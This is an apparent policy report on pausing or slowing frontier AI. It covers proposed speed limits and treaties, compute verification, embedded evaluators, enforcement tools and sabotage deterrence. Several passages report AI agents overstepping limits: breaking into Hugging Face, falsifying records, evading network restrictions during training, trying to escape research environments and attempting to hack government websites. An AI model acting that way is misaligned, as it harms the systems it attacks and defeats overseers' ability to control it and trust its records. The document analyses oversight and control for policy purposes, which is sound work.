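If k is 2, Anthropic's 14-day wait delays the company by a week, and the proposed law would delay it by 30 to 45 days. As k grows, the delay approaches the full wait, so the rule would cause the longest delay in the situation Amodei fears. If each model could build its successor in a day, a 60-day wait would limit the company to about six generations a year, while the 14-day wait would allow about 24.

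A company could weaken the rule by making many small improvements and denying that any one of them produces a much more capable model. The rule also does not stop anyone from training a much larger model with human researchers and last year's AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further and objects to Anthropic's whole strategy of staying near the front to set a good example. He argues that this encourages rivals both to race towards superintelligence and to copy Anthropic's safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate.

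Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's main training from November to January to improve security and alignment, and it will wait longer if it is not satisfied. The company says no incident prompted the delay. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what models are doing.

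OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, before they know what the model can do, which is an advantage over most tests.

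Perplexity is a poor measure for comparing companies because it depends on the text used to measure it and on how a model divides words into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that it is hard to compare across laboratories and misses the gains from letting a model reason step by step. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI has not proposed where to set the initial limit, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

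The main proposals differ most in who decides and what ends the restriction:

| Proposal | What stops | Who decides | How long | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training beyond GPT-4 | Developers, or governments if they refuse | At least 6 months | Not specified |
| Alaga and Schuett | Work related to a model that fails tests | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Until fixed | Agreed safety thresholds |
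| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Open-ended | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | The United States and China | Possibly decades | Proven alignment methods and other safeguards |
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of a new model to build the next | Law and regulators | 60 to 90 days per model | Time, unless extended |
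| OpenAI's limits | Progress past a capability threshold | Industry standards | Until safeguards are adequate | Evidence of safeguards |

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI is the clearest example so far of a frontier developer stopping work because of its own safety failures. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it stopped its models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then allowed this work to resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the slowdown to preliminary evidence that the company's unreleased Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework.

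The pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported on 19 August that the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wanted to study smaller runs, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before starting it. The company set no date or numerical standard for starting the run, and it is unclear when the run began.

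OpenAI also introduced a standing rule for shorter pauses. When monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the next incident, on 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions, and staff took two and a half hours after the alert to shut the task down, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

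OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more attacks on its own defences. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that the company abandoned further training of the model involved.

OpenAI resumed frontier model training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of AI agents had tried to break out of the research environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company also barred internet access. The public learned of the restart only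 on 23 October.

These pauses helped OpenAI find and fix real weaknesses. The September conditions were also much clearer than those the bird flu researchers set in 2012. But as in 2012, the people who wanted to resume decided when they had met the conditions. OpenAI followed most of Alaga and Schuett's steps, but apparently no rival stopped with it. Altman and Brockman say the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and complain that they make such decisions without knowing what other companies do.

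### How governments have responded

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within two days. Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping and that companies should do what they could themselves before seeking state support, mainly for international coordination (Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026)). Inc. Russia reports that 1,178 employees of leading AI companies signed an appeal asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow frontier AI if necessary.

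President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the essay, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express also quotes him saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter". Yet that same month Trump signed the voluntary White House accord with AI companies, which Amodei says advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration seems willing to accept safety checks as long as they do not make America lose its lead.

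China's leaders call for AI to stay under human control and have proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, but they have not endorsed a halt or a limit on training. Since China trails the United States, a freeze would keep it in second place unless the terms gave it something in return. MIRI's draft offers China equal power with the United States on the Executive Council, which would be a substantial concession by Washington.

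In September 2025, more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others at the United Nations called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within another year, backed by independent oversight. Such a framework could include a moratorium but would not have to.

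### Slowing down together may be illegal

Competition law is an obstacle to any private agreement to slow down. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing development amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors.

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but a company may stop its own training, so OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay do not raise an antitrust problem by themselves. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. Endorsing a rival's essay looks like weak evidence of an agreement. A private deal between companies to delay new models would be much riskier. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from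 an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous work. The court held that such arguments should be made to Congress.

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett identified antitrust law as a major obstacle to coordinated pausing. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be following a government requirement rather than an agreement among themselves.

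### Would rivals simply continue?

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up within perhaps a couple of years. They conclude that a halt must be global. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, but thinks that is enough to allow some slowing if export controls keep advanced chips out of China.

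The New Indian Express sees a tension in the plan, which asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Citing the race model of Roussel and colleagues, it argues that a country that is behind stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. These positions are compatible if the delay is short, because the existing lead can absorb a few months of caution but not a halt of several years.

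American rivals are a more immediate problem for companies that slow down voluntarily. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Companies are therefore likely to keep their delays short unless the law requires all of them to delay.

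### The cost of waiting

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty would mean giving up real benefits, although people could still use existing models and specialised medical AI.

A rough calculation shows how the disagreement depends on the length of a halt and how much it reduces the risk of human extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, a one-year halt would result in 60 million deaths. It would save as many lives in expectation if it reduced extinction risk by 0.75 percentage points. If the total risk were 10%, even a halt that removed all of it would cause more expected deaths than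 it prevented if it lasted longer than about 13 years.

The calculation seems to support a short halt more than one lasting decades, but it counts only people alive now, and AI will not end all deaths at once. MIRI's leaders also think the risk is far above 10%. The crucial question is how much safer each extra year makes AI, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

### Defining what to stop

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test for that capability, their draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the prohibition therefore covers computation and listed research, both of which officials can define.

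The treaty would also stop many harmless models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they point out that no one can predict this reliably before training. OpenAI's perplexity thresholds would interfere less with harmless work, but they could miss dangerous abilities. There is good reason to accept false alarms in a halt meant to prevent an irreversible disaster, but a permanent licensing system would need better measurements.

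### Who would gain

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says Amodei's plan would let companies with many lawyers write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asks who would restrain the officials with the power to switch AI off. Altman has acknowledged that it is hard to slow down without closing the market to competitors or appearing to collude. Le Pogam's suspicion about the rules is reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI would profit from rules that only large firms could afford to follow. But a waiting period that applied only to frontier models would do little to protect them from small companies, which do not train such models.

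MIRI's draft could protect incumbents more. Nobody could train a new model to compete with those already on sale, so the present leaders might keep their customers for decades. Open-weight models would provide some competition but would fall under the same cap on post-training. Governments could regulate prices or tax the profits, but the draft does not address either option. Scher and colleagues reply to the related fear of authoritarian government by arguing that superintelligence controlled by a few people would concentrate power far more than inspectors would.

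### Too long or too short

A halt might continue after the reasons for it no longer apply. MIRI's suggested conditions for ending it include a track record of solving alignment problems over several years, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. Since the United States and China must both agree to loosen the limits, either could block a safe restart. In the earlier example, where each party wrongly objects 16% of the time, at least one of the two would block a worthwhile step 29% of the time. Regular review dates would help, but both countries would still have a veto.

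The opposite danger is that the treaty collapses suddenly. The draft keeps AI chips under monitoring, so a country that abandoned the treaty could start a large training run almost immediately. With a fleet the size of OpenAI's, it could match Grok 4 in under a week. Scher and colleagues considered decommissioning the chips and their supply chain, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips so that people could continue using current AI, and they rely on other countries to detect and stop a violator in time.

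## Finding and stopping an actor that does not comply

Governments can enforce a halt only if they can detect violations. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. The New Indian Express points out that the treaty covered only tests that countries could detect from a distance. An international network of sensors has since closed most of that gap and detected all six of North Korea's underground tests. Nobody has built anything comparable for AI, and most AI experiments produce much less for a sensor to find.

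### What outsiders can see

| Activity | What outsiders can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | Seismic waves, radioactive particles | The bomb's design |
| Large release of sulphur in the stratosphere | Aircraft flights, haze that satellites can measure | How long the operator will continue |
| Frontier training run | Buildings, power supply, chip purchases | Whether the chips are training a model, and what it can do |
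| Internal deployment | Almost nothing | The model's abilities and the work it does |
| Test using agents | Nothing, unless the agents get out | The task and the safeguards |

The largest training runs are the easiest to find because they use so much electricity. Repeating the Grok 4 run in 100 days would take about 102,000 H100 chips, which would draw roughly 140 megawatts with cooling. But a run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, would take only about 205 chips over the same 100 days and use about as much electricity as a supermarket.

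Outsiders who know that a data centre exists still can't tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. This is a problem for Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. He compares the limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Satellites could count missile silos, but no instrument measures how much of a company's research its AI is doing.

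### Checking what the chips compute

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that current methods for studying a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything to another country. The board, a group of scientists who advise the Secretary-General, thinks it more promising to verify the use of computing power, because chips are physical and measurable and few companies make them. A full system would have five steps:

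| Step | Possible now | Still research |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips | Sales records, satellite images, power use | Location signals that a hostile owner cannot fake |
| Declare the work | Reports from developers and cloud companies | Little, since the obstacles are political |
| Check the declarations | Audits of logs, with the owner's cooperation | Meters and chips that rival states would trust |
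| Inspect the site | Visits and interviews, if the host agrees | Ways to rule out hidden work without seeing everything |
| Protect secrets | Encrypted testing, against ordinary attackers | Protection against the best intelligence services |

Scher and colleagues would locate chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, intelligence, power-consumption monitoring and short-notice inspections. Their draft would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At Grok 4's efficiency, they would take about 13 days to pass 10^22 FLOP, where the draft requires approval, and three and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where it bans training. A cheater could link 100 such clusters for about $50 million and reach the banned level in 13 days if the slow connections between them caused no delay. In practice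 they would cause some, but researchers are getting better at training across separate sites.

The UN board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and cloud companies confirm this notification before supplying the computing power. This would work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their hardware, but Google has no outside supplier to check on it.

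Inspectors could check declarations by repeating some of the work. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could then rerun randomly chosen segments and see whether they got the same weights. If a share f of the segments is false and inspectors rerun n of them:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

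If 1% of the segments are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. But the method requires access to the code and data, and it does not find chips the developer never declared.

Power meters and sensors on the cables between chips would reveal less of the company's work. They could show whether the pattern of activity looks like training, but not what the model is learning. Training also looks increasingly like ordinary use, because much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to the model attempting huge numbers of tasks.

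Some recent chips offer confidential computing, which lets an evaluator run an agreed test on a developer's model and get the score without seeing the weights or revealing the questions to the developer. The UN board doubts that this would withstand every state-level attack. It also suggests neutral data centres that rival states would build and guard together.

Experts disagree widely about whether states could rely on verification mechanisms built into the chips. The board reports estimates of what this would take that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", so Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. Inspectors could start work at known sites fairly soon if the United States and China let them in. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two countries use their new AI dialogue to prepare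 verification measures, but neither is known to have agreed to any.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to give independent evaluators about the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions.

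Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few predefined categories, but it cannot veto publication. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom; SecureBio, which studies biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

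OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
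- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the projects are short, that evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and that nobody has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

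Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic calls the comparison imperfect. Financial ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Accenture, Anthropic's first named evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argue against such ties.

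None of these evaluators is known to have a duty to report to any government. The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September calls for an external auditor to report to a committee of each company's board. It creates no legal requirements, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding.

A foreign government will therefore learn only what evaluators publish, and some of the most relevant findings may stay private. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one behind the Medicare breach. METR has a right to publish, but that is a poor substitute for a private warning. Evaluators could be much more useful to other countries if their contracts let them warn a victim's cybersecurity agency directly.

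Evaluators also depend on records that AI agents might falsify, as they did at Hugging Face. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several weaknesses.

### Insiders and outside observers

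Employees can reveal activity that satellites cannot detect. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the state's attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger. It does not list foreign governments among the recipients of protected reports, so an engineer who warned the Australian government directly would take a greater legal risk.

OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had improperly shared information while working with outsiders. Mowshowitz leaves open whether the dismissals were justified but expects them to discourage others. An official channel for urgent warnings would help because employees would not have to guess what they may disclose and to whom.

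Politicians have had little success getting information by asking for it. Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter of 2 September that OpenAI had not released the logs he requested (Office of Representative Casar (2026)). A week later Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its incidents (Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026)). A single member of Congress cannot issue a subpoena, so OpenAI could decline without breaking the law.

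Outsiders can sometimes detect AI agents by the traces they leave. In September 2026, Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed the same day that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on other government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's. OpenAI also credits two outside testing partners with identifying incidents in which its models exceeded the limits of a test.

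Such discoveries are valuable because they do not depend on the developer's honesty. But they come after an agent has escaped, and the uncertainty expressed by "apparently" matters if a government wants to punish someone. Outsiders are also unlikely to detect a dangerous test that stays inside the company.

### Ways to stop a developer

| Means | Who can use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The developer's home state | Ends at the border |
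| Chip controls | States that control part of the supply chain | Installed chips keep working |
| Liability | Victims and public prosecutors | Usually comes after the harm |
| Criminal law | States with jurisdiction over the people or the damage | Usually requires intent |
| Cutting off money or computing | Investors and cloud companies | Rich companies with their own chips can continue |
| Loss of market access | Large markets such as the EU | Weak against models not for sale |

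A licence is the most direct tool because the government can refuse permission before a training run begins, but the United States does not formally license frontier training. Chip controls work more slowly. If suppliers stopped selling to OpenAI tomorrow, it could keep training on the chips it already has, but a company without new chips would fall behind over a few years.

Fines have to be large to influence companies that spend billions on training. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on research and internal computing about every 44 minutes in the first half of 2026. The EU can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off its market. California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general says showed a loss of control. A large award could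 make the whole industry more careful, but courts may take years to decide.

Hacking laws generally require an intent to break in, which may be a problem for any charges that result from Australia's inquiry into the Medicare breach. Criminal penalties would work better against executives who knowingly defied a clear ban. They also affect people whom a fine would not, as He Jiankui's prison sentence did.

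### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government showed in June that a home state can act quickly. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got them back on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during talks with US officials, according to Fortune's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks* (2026).

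This was possible because Anthropic's offices and staff are in the United States, and the Commerce Department already had the power to act without waiting for Congress. The models also ran on servers Anthropic controlled, so the company could withdraw them from every customer at once. Neither Anthropic nor the government could have recalled an open-weight model this way.

The episode is weaker evidence about experiments, because withdrawing a model from customers does not stop its developer from using or testing it internally. To halt a training run, officials would have to know about it and then check that it had stopped.

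Acting quickly also has drawbacks. Lawfare, an American legal publication, concluded in October that the administration had in practice created a licensing system, which its own executive order had ruled out. As of early November, officials were refusing to release information about the testing framework. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether such an order is about safety.

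A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the government to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent before it could block a model. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised this as "an enormously high bar", according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It would be especially hard to meet for an internal test, since the company holds most of the evidence. A better rule might let officials stop an activity immediately for a few days but require them to justify any longer halt in court.

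### What other countries can do

Most governments have no power to stop a frontier developer's test. Australia can block a company's products or refuse to buy them, but neither would stop a test in California. Public criticism had some effect on OpenAI after the Medicare breach because the company cares about its reputation and its customers, so criticism might not work against a secretive laboratory.

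Smaller countries would have more influence as a group. If Australia, Canada, Japan and the EU made access to their markets depend on how a developer runs its internal tests, the developer could not easily ignore them. A few states also control parts of the hardware supply. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures most of those chips in Taiwan, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. But these governments would be reluctant to use this power against American companies, because they depend on the United States for security or trade.

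A government that learns of a specific danger can protect its own networks, for example by blocking traffic from a test. It can also ask the developer's home state to intervene, using the duty to prevent cross-border harm as a legal argument.

### Moving abroad, training smaller models and acting in secret

A developer can copy a model's weights to another country within hours. It can't move a large data centre, but it can rent computing power abroad, and the UN board warns that developers could avoid location checks this way. Chinese companies have already relied on overseas data centres to use Nvidia chips they could not import. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes an American rule, in force since 19 November, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that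 Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips in overseas data centres. This suggests that chip controls can slow a developer considerably.

Smaller training runs will be harder to control, and as methods improve, a dangerous run could eventually fit in an ordinary office building. Monitoring chip sales would still help, but officials would have to follow many more buyers. Agent tests already need so little hardware that chip controls are almost useless against them. To find and stop these tests, a government has to rely on insiders, evaluators and rules for the companies that hold the most capable models.

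A state-run project is even harder to find and stop. The state can exempt itself from its own licensing rules, classify evaluators' reports, and prosecute people who reveal the work. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while biologists elsewhere were pausing their experiments, and an AI programme on a military site would be at least as difficult to inspect. Only other powerful states could put much pressure on the state running it.

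### Sabotage as a deterrent

One form of pressure is the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI. States that expect sabotage have little reason to rush. The three call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

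The threatened responses escalate in stages. A state would begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks against data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres only if those measures failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend making these stages clear in advance and building data centres far from cities. The plan's main attraction is that it requires neither a treaty nor the consent of the state it is meant to restrain.

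Critics doubt that the threat would work. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned in 2025 whether states could tell when a rival was close to a breakthrough, and whether attacks would reliably stop its work. David Abecassis of MIRI, a co-author of the draft treaty, has argued that deterrence needs a clear line that others can see a state approaching. No event as obvious as a missile launch marks the point when a model becomes superintelligent.

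If states enforce a moratorium by bombing data centres, a false alarm could start a war. Suppose that one of 100 large data centres is running a forbidden project, and that intelligence agencies have a 90% chance of identifying it and a 5% chance of wrongly accusing each innocent site. They would accuse about six sites on average, and each accusation would have only about a 15% chance of being right. Better intelligence would improve these odds, but most states would still hesitate to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed state.

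Past attacks on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and some historians think this pushed Iraq into a larger, secret nuclear programme. An AI project would be harder to set back for long, because its developer can keep copies of the weights and code in many places.

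The threat of sabotage also conflicts with a duty to give notice. A government that reported the location and date of a large training run would be telling its rivals where and when to attack. If it expected an attack, it would have good reason to hide the run instead, which would make verification and emergency warnings less reliable. Covert sabotage might still delay a reckless project for a while, but openly threatening it seems likely to undermine the information-sharing that a negotiated limit would need.
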